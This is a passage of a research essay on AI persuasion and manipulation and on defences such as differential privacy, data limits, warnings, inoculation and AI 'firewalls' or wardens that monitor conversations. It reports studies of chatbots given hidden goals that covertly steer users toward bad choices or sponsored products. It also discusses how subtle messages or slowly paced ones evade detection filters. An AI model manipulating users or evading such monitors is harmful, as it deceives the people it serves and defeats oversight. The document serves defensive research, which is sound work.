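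Feedback from a person may help a manipulator more than background facts about them. The adversary in the square-choosing game steered players by reacting to their choices, without knowing their age or politics. The generic chatbots in the persuasion experiments also adapted to people by reading and answering each reply. Those experiments therefore measured how much a little advance information adds to a conversation that already responds to the person. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that their null result may be a lower bound, and that better models or other methods might make personalization work.

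Researchers don't seem to have tested a persuader that observes one person for months, tries different approaches and learns from the results. Its advantage could be large, or it could be small if people change too much for old observations to help. Small effects in short experiments can't settle this, so a defender who relied on them would be taking a risk.

Manipulators can also use personal data for purposes other than choosing an argument. Matz and colleagues warn that a casino could aim its advertisements at people with traits associated with pathological gambling. Even if everyone saw the same advertisement, the casino would do harm by picking the people most likely to lose control. Someone who identifies the owner of an anonymous account can threaten or impersonate that person without knowing anything about their personality. Limiting data would make these attacks harder even if tailored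 arguments turned out to be useless.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person's data from a calculation on many people's. The calculation must include some randomness. Call it *M*, and take any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. *M* is differentially private at level ε if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

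Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If a company would get a certain result 10 percent of the time without Anna's data, it would get that result between about 9.05 and 11.05 percent of the time with her data. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's answers to a question about gambling and thinks Anna is equally likely to have said yes or no. After seeing the result, the attacker could be at most 52.5 percent sure of her answer.

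A company can publish a count with this guarantee by adding random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, or 10 people here. An error of 10 makes a count of 12 useless but hardly affects a count of 3,000. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. After 50 releases at 0.1 each, the guaranteed limit is a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which is very little protection.

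The guarantee covers only what Anna contributes to the database, so others can still draw conclusions about her from other people's data. Suppose 10,000 volunteers who shop after midnight join a study, and 3,000 of them buy something when told that an offer ends in an hour. With noise of about 10 people, the published rate will still be very close to 30 percent. Anna refused to join, but a shop that sees her browsing at one in the morning can still use the result on her. Differential privacy ensures that the result would have been almost the same if she had joined.

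For their campaigns, Matz and colleagues used a database of volunteers who had taken a personality test and shared their likes. They learned from it that people who liked the television series *Stargate* tended to be introverts, and could then target millions of people without testing any of them. Adding noise to the volunteers' averages would have protected their scores, but probably wouldn't have made the targeting much less accurate.

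People can therefore protect themselves from this kind of inference only by hiding the behavior that links them to others, which is hard when that behavior is as ordinary as shopping at a certain hour. A law could instead restrict what companies do with such inferences, no matter whose data they came from.

### Collecting less, keeping it at home and deleting it

Data minimization means collecting or sharing only what a task requires. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested a version of it on an AI assistant that booked trips for fictional users. The assistant could read a user's calendar, emails and medical records. It negotiated with another AI that played a travel agent and sometimes tried to extract private details. Without protection, private data leaked in 70 percent of cases. When the researchers added a filter that reduced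 the user's data to what the booking needed, leaks fell to under 2 percent. The filter had no contact with the travel agent, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make exceptions.

Travel is a favorable case because it is fairly clear what a travel agent needs to know, much clearer than what a companion or therapist needs to know. Even necessary information can give the recipient leverage. For example, a travel agent who knows a customer's budget can push a more expensive hotel that only just fits it.

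Removing sensitive details from text only partly prevents a model from inferring them. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymizer over the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent, although the tool had deleted every place name it detected. The tool roughly halved the model's accuracy on facts that the comments stated openly, but accuracy on the facts that human readers had found hardest to infer fell only from 69 to 62 percent. A chatbot can also ask for missing details. Staab and colleagues gave one a hidden instruction to discover simulated users' age, sex and location through friendly conversation. It was right 59 percent of the time, even though the simulated users had been instructed not to reveal these facts.

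Local processing runs the software on the person's own device, so their data stays there. This protects against leaks from a company's servers and makes it harder for the company to pool one customer's history with everyone else's. But an assistant that runs on someone's phone can still manipulate them if its developer trained it to, even if it never sends the developer any data. If the phone reports which advertisements the user clicked, the developer also gets the feedback it needs to improve the next version.

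Deletion works best before anyone has copied the data. Desai and colleagues note that deleting posts doesn't remove them from the parameters of models already trained on them, and that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author. Deletion still keeps posts out of future training data and later searches. Models of a person also go out of date. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began, but a poor one after everybody had started watching. Cutting off new data would slowly make an attacker's model less accurate, although a home address or a fear of abandonment may stay useful for decades.

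Limits on experiments would interrupt the later steps, in which a company tests messages and learns from the responses. They are promising if feedback is what would make a personal model dangerous. They would also help where differential privacy can't, because a company barred from testing a manipulative message on anyone can't learn which kinds of people fall for it. But companies use the same kind of test to find out whether a payment page works, and a blanket ban would stop that too. A narrower rule could require consent or outside review when a test tries to change users' moods, beliefs or spending. It would have to cover software that learns from people's reactions and constantly adjusts what it shows them, even when no one has set up an experiment.

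None of these limits would constrain a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. An attacker with a few dollars and a person's public posts can already learn a good deal about that person. The limits would be most effective against companies that have a reputation to lose and regulators to answer to, which are also the companies best placed to watch people for years.

### Why a protective assistant needs the same data

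Even without information about its user, a cognitive firewall can check facts and find evidence that a persuader left out, which would catch much of what current AI persuaders do. Other attacks can be detected only with information about the target. An advertisement for a holiday looks harmless unless the firewall has information that the user's mother has just died. The firewall also needs a record of someone's past views to detect that they have drifted over a year, and a record of a gambler's habit of chasing losses to warn him that an offer exploits it. A firewall that could do all this would hold the data that a manipulator would most want, and neural data would make the problem worse.

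Computer security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025) that a good assistant will need access to "our most intimate personal interactions", but that no current system can be trusted with them. He proposes keeping each person's data in a store that is separate from any AI. The owner would decide which systems may see which parts, and could withdraw permission and check who had looked. The store would have to keep attackers from altering data as well as reading it, because someone who inserted false records of what a user wants could turn an honest assistant against her.

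Schneier argues that an AI can't easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. That seems too hopeful, because a user who knows that her assistant has read about her mother's death still can't tell whether it mentioned a holiday to comfort her or to earn a commission. The data store controls who gets the data, but not what an AI does after legitimately reading it.

The separation is still worth having because it could give the defender an advantage. If the assistant can consult a full and accurate record while outsiders have to guess from fragments, it will know its user better than an attacker does. A small program with access to the intimate records could also answer only narrow questions, such as whether the user is recently bereaved, so that the system that talks to her never sees the rest. Each answer reveals something, so the program would have to limit the questions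 too. The advantage disappears if the records leak or if the assistant's owner has something to sell.

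## Helping people detect and resist manipulation

Limits on personal data do little against a persuader with a good general argument, and current AI systems seem to persuade mainly with such arguments. People therefore also need ways to resist the messages that reach them. Labels and warnings can make people more wary, training can teach them to recognize manipulative techniques, and a cognitive firewall can monitor a conversation and intervene.

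### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write a message in favor of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with plausible values from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of the effect.

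Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The messages relied on evidence and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such arguments seem credible whoever makes them. The word "expert" in the label may also have made the AI sound more authoritative than an ordinary label would. Few people had firm views on the obscure policies in the study, so it doesn't show how a label would affect messages about abortion or immigration.

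Labels may also have drawbacks. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that telling readers at the outset that AI had written a public health message made the message less credible, and readers retained 17 percent less of the information. Telling them afterwards was worse for the institution, because they then trusted the source less. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which AI labels made accurate information less credible and often made misinformation more credible. If that result holds up, a labeling rule could sometimes help people who use AI to spread misinformation.

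Warning people about a persuader's motives has worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that tried to change their minds about a political issue. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments, the notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent, with plausible values from 37 to 60 percent. Also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

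In absolute terms, the reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale. The percentage is also hard to interpret exactly. The AI usually argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time anyway, so some of the change in the unwarned group may not have been persuasion. In that case, the notice blocked more than half of the real effect.

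The warning may have worked where the label didn't because it gave people a better reason for doubt. An argument deserves less weight if someone selected it to change the reader's mind, but not merely because a machine wrote it. However, the studies also differed in other ways, and the pop-up about microtargeting in an earlier pilot study had no significant effect even though it also revealed a motive.

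Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But they did not test whether the notice would also halve the effect of an honest AI, such as one that corrects a conspiracy theory. A warning that makes people resist good and bad arguments equally would protect them from manipulators but also make them harder to inform.

### Training people in advance

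Psychologists have worried about the same problem with inoculation, which exposes people to weakened forms of manipulation so they can resist stronger ones later. William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that used YouTube ad slots to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos with mild examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. People who play a producer of misinformation in the game *Bad News* afterwards rate tweets that use common manipulative techniques as less reliable.

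Critics object that training like this may teach people to distrust everything. Someone who called every headline false would catch all the false ones, so lower ratings for misinformation don't show by themselves that the training worked. Researchers therefore measure discernment, the difference between people's ratings of true and false items. If training lowers someone's average rating of true headlines from 7 to 6 and of false ones from 4 to 3, the difference is still 3, so the person has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false.

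The evidence mostly goes against this criticism. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies with 7,286 people, in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it but didn't make them better at telling true claims from false ones unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. That makes sense, because true claims can be emotional too, such as a friend's accurate but frightening warning.

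Protection also tends to fade over weeks or months, so people may need repeated "booster" sessions. Most of this research used headlines, posts and videos, which don't change in response to a reader's skepticism.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested advance training in live conversations, where a chatbot can adapt. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one point, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than another nearby. People without any protection went along with 71.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions. Briefing people beforehand on the chatbot's five techniques did not significantly reduce this, even when they also had to write their own example.

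Alerts during the conversation did help. A separate AI monitored the chat, and a cartoon dog barked whenever the AI detected manipulation. This cut compliance to 53.7 percent. Another group had to write a reply to each alert before continuing. They complied 63 percent of the time, not significantly different from the unprotected group or the group with simple alerts. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefings.

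Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged it 4 percent of the time and accepted the suggestion that came with it 77 percent of the time. People who received alerts resisted manipulation more often but did not flag significantly more of it. If recognizing manipulation and resisting it are separate skills, a course that improves scores on a recognition test may do little to change people's decisions.

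### What a cognitive firewall can do

A cognitive firewall detects possible manipulation on a person's behalf and can respond in several ways. The table shows what these responses might look like if an AI financial adviser urged someone to buy a particular fund "today only".

| Response | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The message, with a note that the adviser earns a fee on this fund | The user may ignore the note or start to distrust honest advisers |
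| Annotate | The message, with "today only" highlighted as pressure and missing figures added | Reading the notes takes time and attention |
| Rewrite | The fund's terms and figures without the urgency | The user no longer sees what the adviser wrote |
| Delay | The message tomorrow morning | Some deadlines are real |
| Block | Nothing | The offer may have been a good one |

The responses lower in the table generally rely more on the firewall and less on the user's judgment, so they can do more damage if the firewall is mistaken or corrupted. Researchers have mainly tested warnings and annotations, which leave the final decision to the user. Developers can also instruct the persuading AI to be truthful, but this doesn't help against attackers who run their own models.

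Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested annotations that flag manipulation on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulating them. From then on, these participants saw a tag under each manipulative reply naming the kind of pressure, and could click it to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the motive it might serve. On a 100-point scale, participants without annotations moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with annotations moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

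Some of this protection may have come from the opening notice, because a single warning halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Smith and colleagues did not test the notice without the tags. They also did not test the system with an honest chatbot, so the study can't show how often people would have rejected good advice.

Few participants confronted the chatbot, even after learning what it was doing. Less than 5 percent of their messages challenged its motives, and about 40 percent offered no resistance. The annotations lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. A firewall may need to recommend what to do next, since someone who learns that an adviser is manipulative may still have nobody else to ask.

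### The "LLM Wardens" experiment

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a firewall that gives such recommendations and measured how often it interferes with honest advice. The firewall, called a "warden", is a second AI that reads the conversation and sends the user private notes when it suspects manipulation. It can't see the other AI's hidden reasoning or block its messages.

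Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could access, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker candidate or the fund that paid the broker the highest fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the others had none. The researchers deliberately used an older and weaker model for the warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than for the adversary (Gemini 3 Flash).

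The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task, 38 in the board presentation task and 19 in the hiring task, though the hiring result could be due to chance.

The warden also made honest AIs less useful. When an honest AI was helping them, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden watching than without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to pick the fund with the best expected return as suspicious. Some false alarms were harmless, however. When the warden objected to a coding assistant's reasonable request for access to a folder, people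 usually sent the necessary file themselves.

Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 10 conversations in 1,000 involve an adversary. On these figures, a warden would prevent

10 × 0.35 = 3.5 bad decisions

and spoil

990 × 0.086 ≈ 85 good ones.

The warden would prevent as many mistakes as it causes only if about one conversation in five were adversarial. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although letting an attacker into all of one's files is much worse than turning down a slightly better fund. Still, it suggests using a warden like this one for negotiations with a seller's AI or for high-stakes decisions, and setting it to intervene much less readily in everyday conversations.

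Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another AI took the user's place. Wardens cut the adversaries' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but they also cut honest AIs' success rate by 14.8 points. Adversaries' success rate was 23 points lower with full explanations than with a bare notice of risk. This result may not apply to humans, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did. People in the main experiment may have become more careful simply because they knew something was watching the conversation. In the simulations, instructing the simulated user to be skeptical worked nearly as well as many of the wardens.

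### Why subtle manipulation is harder to catch

These firewalls faced adversaries that had no particular reason to avoid detection, but an attacker who expected a filter would try to write messages that got past it. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark called Persuaficial to measure how much such evasion helps. They collected persuasive texts written by humans from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and the forum r/ChangeMyView. Four language models then paraphrased the texts, made the persuasion stronger, made it subtler, or wrote freely from a one-sentence summary, producing about 65,000 texts in six languages.

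The researchers then asked four language models to judge which texts were persuasive, and scored their answers with F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags neutral ones. In English, scores were about 10 percent higher for the freely written texts than for the human originals, 5 percent higher for the intensified versions, and about 20 percent lower for the subtle ones. The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. Perhaps the first two kinds were easier to detect because models overdo it when asked to persuade.

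So a filter that does well against ordinary AI propaganda may do much worse once attackers ask the AI to be subtle. The detectors were general-purpose models without special training, and better ones might close the gap. Modzelewski and colleagues also did not measure whether the subtle texts still changed anyone's mind. If hiding the persuasion also weakens it, a filter does some good even when it misses a message, because the attacker had to make the message less persuasive to get it through.

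A filter for manipulation has a harder task, since it has to separate manipulation from honest persuasion as well as from neutral text. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the annotations from the chatbot's plan, where it chose a tactic before writing each reply, but a real attacker would not share that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The 78 percent reduction is therefore an estimate of what nearly perfect detection could achieve.

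The warden and the barking dog did work using only the text, but their tasks may have been easier. The warden only had to detect that someone was pushing the user toward a bad decision, and the barking dog had to detect five techniques that human judges could also identify fairly reliably.

Identifying manipulative techniques may be the wrong goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. An AI with a covert goal discussed public policy, finance or health with them, and in some conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. How often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. A filter that counted them would block some clumsy, ineffective messages and let through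 effective ones that used none.

### Christiano's argument for defender parity

In an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Wei Dai argued that attackers have a natural advantage. An attacker's AI can learn from clear feedback, because it can check whether the target adopts a belief or does what the attacker wants. A defender's AI has to learn the difference between manipulation and useful discussion, which nobody knows how to specify well enough to train for. Christiano argued that a defender should instead predict what a message will do to the person who reads it.

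Christiano's reply is that the ability to manipulate someone is roughly the ability to recognize the manipulation. His argument has three premises.

1. To manipulate a person on purpose, an attacker has to know that a message is likely to make that person believe or do something for reasons he or she would not endorse.
2. A defender who is as capable and as well informed as the attacker can know this too.
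3. A defender who knows it can respond, for instance by explaining the error, blocking the message or giving less weight to what the person says after reading it.

If the premises hold, defender parity is enough for a good defense. Defender parity is the assumption that the defender's AI is as capable and as well informed as the attacker's. The defender's AI would only need to notice when a particular message was about to lead a particular person into a mistake, so it would not need a definition of manipulation that covered every technique.

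Christiano adds a more formal argument about an assistant that acts on its user's behalf by estimating what she would conclude after ideal reflection, using what she actually says as evidence. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push its estimate in any chosen direction, for the same reason that a persuader can't shift an ideal reasoner's beliefs on average. The attacker may still change the user's mind, but the assistant will then treat her new opinion as weaker evidence. This protects her interests better than her mental autonomy, because her beliefs have still changed and her assistant now discounts what she tells it.

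The first premise holds for an attacker who plans each message, but a company can also discover what works by trying thousands of messages on its customers. A defender of equal ability lacks this information unless it has run similar tests or seen the results. Equal intelligence is therefore not enough, and equal information may be harder to get. The defender may have its own advantage if it holds a fuller record of the user than the company does.

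Some evidence suggests that a defender can be effective without being as capable as the attacker. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, adversaries succeeded 34.7 percent of the time when there was no warden, 13.5 percent against a warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting, and 10.8 percent against a warden as capable as themselves. But these adversaries had not trained against wardens, and results from a few capability levels among current models can't show what would happen if the gap were much larger.

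Besides filtering, Christiano expects people to ignore most messages from strangers, and he suggests that senders could put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Then even a defender that caught manipulation only occasionally, or only afterwards, would make each attempt expensive. He also accepts that some people would be more careful than others, and that those easiest to manipulate might lose their influence over events for a time.

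### How a series of messages gives an attacker away

Suppose an attacker's AI writes 100 messages that an honest person might plausibly have sent, then sends the one that will push the reader furthest toward some conclusion. If the strength of the messages' push follows a bell curve, the strongest of the 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average honest message.

One such message doesn't prove manipulation, because about one honest message in 160 pushes at least that hard by chance. But the attacker pushes this hard every time, so after *n* messages the pushes add up to about 2.5 × *n*. An honest sender's total is typically only about √*n* from zero, because pushes in opposite directions largely cancel out. After ten messages, the attacker's total is about 25, while an honest sender's is typically about 3 from zero and would almost never reach 25 by chance.

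The attacker can avoid detection for longer by choosing messages less selectively. Sending the better of two messages, instead of the best of 100, gives an average push of only 0.56. Ten of these add up to 5.6, which a defender could reasonably attribute to luck. But one a day for a year would add up to about 206, compared with a typical total of 19 from chance alone, so a defender that keeps long records could still detect the slower attack. Spreading the messages among many senders or targets would hide it better, unless the defenders compared their records.

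Parity lets the defender in this example rate each message's push as accurately as the attacker can. The defender also knows that the average push of honest messages is zero, but parity does not guarantee that knowledge.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai asks what happens when the manipulation concerns philosophy or ethics. He imagines telling his AI to talk to Christiano in his name for as long as it takes to get Christiano to adopt some moral theory and start spreading it to his friends. The AI would also try not to set off any filters, and its messages would look like one side of a normal conversation about ethics.

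If the theory is correct, honest arguments will tend to favor it. Suppose each one pushes the reader by 2.5 on average instead of zero. Ten messages from a sincere friend would then add up to 25, just as the attacker's ten messages did. Even if the defender measured the total perfectly, it couldn't tell from that total whether the messages came from the friend or the attacker.

On most practical questions, the defender has another way to check. If an adviser keeps recommending a fund, for example, the defender can look up the fund's fees and returns. It can't check a moral theory this way. Wei Dai thinks a defender could detect a philosophical mistake only if it knew which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out. This objection undermines Christiano's second premise, because the defender can predict that a message will change the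 reader's mind but can't tell whether that would be a mistake.

Wei Dai worried about one possible solution, in which Christiano's AI would model what Wei Dai would naturally say and become suspicious when he said something else, in case an attacker had already manipulated him. But people also change their minds through honest reflection. If Wei Dai reached an unexpected moral conclusion that way, his own AI might advise him not to mention it, because doing so would raise the risk that Christiano's AI would block him. The moral views that spread would then depend on what the filters predicted people would think. Poor filters might also become permanent, since any proposal to improve them could look like an attack.

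Christiano answered that he had a different approach in mind, in which a defender judges the effects of what someone says instead of trying to work out whether the speaker is malicious or compromised. He later said that he had been thinking of people who are attacked while going about their ordinary business. Wei Dai was describing people who try to answer a hard question together when some of them may be sabotaging the effort. Christiano conceded that, in that case, his own proposal would end up looking much like the one Wei Dai had criticized.

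Christiano also accepted that a defender may be able to tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but not whether honest discussion would have led to the same conclusion. The attacker has seen all 100 candidate messages, but the defender sees only the one that arrives. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know that the user and her AI don't, or when she has reasons to defer to a process that involves other people.

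This limit on the concession is plausible, because an equally capable defender could write 100 arguments of its own and see which conclusion they tend to support. But it couldn't do that if the honest arguments drew on other people's experiences, as many moral arguments do. Someone deciding how society should treat a minority, for instance, needs to hear from its members, and testimony invented by an AI is no substitute. Even where no outside knowledge is needed, the defender's 100 arguments would show only what a capable reasoner finds convincing. If capable reasoners can all find the same bad moral argument convincing, as Wei Dai fears, the defender's arguments would contain the same mistake.

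Christiano's fallback was to postpone the hardest moral questions until technology changed more slowly. In the meantime, people could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He thought the problem was not especially hard in principle, but that civilization might still fail to cope with it. He was unsure whether communities could trust one another again afterwards. He worried more that people would never stop arguing about morality online, and would tell their AIs not to protect them from the effects of those arguments.

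## Who controls the filter

If a cognitive firewall stopped every outside manipulator, whoever controlled it would be in the best position to manipulate its user. The firewall has access to everything she reads and writes, so its controller can learn what persuades her. It also selects what reaches her, so the controller can change her mind by leaving things out, without sending her anything false. The controller can also use it to hide evidence of the manipulation. If a newspaper reported that the firewall favored its owner's products, the firewall could drop the story, summarize it without that detail or label it manipulative.

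Hiding the evidence may be the most dangerous of these powers. In the conspiracy theory experiments, a second conversation undid the first because a correction reached the people the AI had misled. A captured firewall could block such a correction. The better a firewall keeps out other influences, the fewer ways its user has to discover that something is wrong, and the more an attacker should value control of it.

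### Four ways to lose control

Theft is the simplest. Someone who stole the credentials a developer uses to send out updates could alter every user's firewall at once.

An owner may also have its own interests. AI companies already disagree about advertising, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google shows ads in its AI search summaries, and OpenAI has tested them below ChatGPT's answers to users of its free and cheapest plans, while Anthropic says that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. An ad below an answer is easy to recognize, but a firewall's user faces the danger that payment might affect the answer itself or which warnings she receives.

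A government can compel an honest owner to act against its users. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) discusses a mild example, a rule requiring AI assistants to show publishers' advertisements in return for access to their content. It resembles the "must-carry" rules that require cable companies to transmit broadcasters' programs. Users would probably prefer an assistant that left out the advertisements. A harsher government could secretly order a firewall's owner to make it hide reports of a protest or flag criticism of officials as manipulation.

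Finally, a firewall may be wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI made their own judgments more biased. When millions of people make separate mistakes, many cancel out, but one popular filter's errors would push all its users the same way. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn of "epistemic drift" as AI systems increasingly curate what people learn.

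### Assistants that serve another interest

Shopping assistants provide some of the best evidence of what a biased owner could do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader who ignored promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

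The last column of the table measures how well people detected the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The column gives the average score.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
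| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The small drop with warnings and labels could be due to chance. Hiding its attempt to persuade made the chatbot less effective, but it still persuaded far more people than the search engine did.

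The chatbots worked largely by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two behaviors predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise for the sponsored books did. The researchers did not assign the behaviors at random, so this is only a correlation. It still matters for firewalls, because they routinely add caveats and shorten descriptions. An owner could make a firewall add more caveats to a competitor's products without the change looking unusual.

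The readers probably lost little. The chatbot's search tool returned five books that matched a request, one of them sponsored, so the sponsored book may have suited them about as well as the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, people in all five groups kept the book at similar rates. After learning about the promotion, people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade were about 5 percentage points less likely to keep it.

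Assistants can steer people toward worse options too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. In problems about emotions, such as a conflict with someone, people moved to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 13 percent when it was neutral. In problems about purchases, the figures were about 60 percent and roughly a third. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made it no more effective, so an owner may only need to give an assistant a hidden aim to steer people this way.

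Users have some defenses. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as another. In the paper's own tests, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such requests work for flights, where the user knows what to compare. They would be harder to use against a firewall that withheld a news story, because the user would have to know there was something to ask about. A model's owner could also train it to resist them.

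### Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favor one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount. Only 10 percent of people found the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant favored their view, and 30 percent when it didn't.

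*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar results from a larger follow-up with 2,582 people. In the first of two experiments, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. The suggestions also had more effect than a plain list of the same arguments, so the information in them can't fully explain the shift. In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's views on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote. Telling people about the bias, before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

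Nobody knows how long these shifts last. But the failure of the warnings fits the results with sponsored books and a third experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tends to agree with its user. A label saying that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably change the AI's effect on their belief that they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

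In contrast, Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning halved the effect of an AI that argued about politics. Perhaps a warning works when people recognize an opponent's argument, but not when an AI influences them while helping with their own task. If so, a one-sentence warning in a firewall's terms of service would do little to protect users from the firewall's owner.

Ranking and summarizing can influence people too. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment on opinions about whether people are born gay or choose to be. Biased search rankings raised the number of participants who favored the promoted answer from 135 to 159. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people's views moved toward the stance of an AI summary, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. In Salvi's experiment,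 listing sponsored books first had only a small effect, and the share of readers who chose one was clearly above the 20 percent expected by chance only when a chatbot listed the books. Position therefore seems to matter more for some decisions than for others.

### When a filter treats a change of mind as suspicious

A firewall could distort opinion even if its owner is honest. If it treats an unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, Wei Dai argues, people may keep new conclusions to themselves for fear that others' filters will block them, and moral and intellectual progress will come to depend on which changes of mind the filters treat as normal. If developers then trained the next filters on what people were still willing to say to one another, those filters would be even more likely to flag unexpected views.

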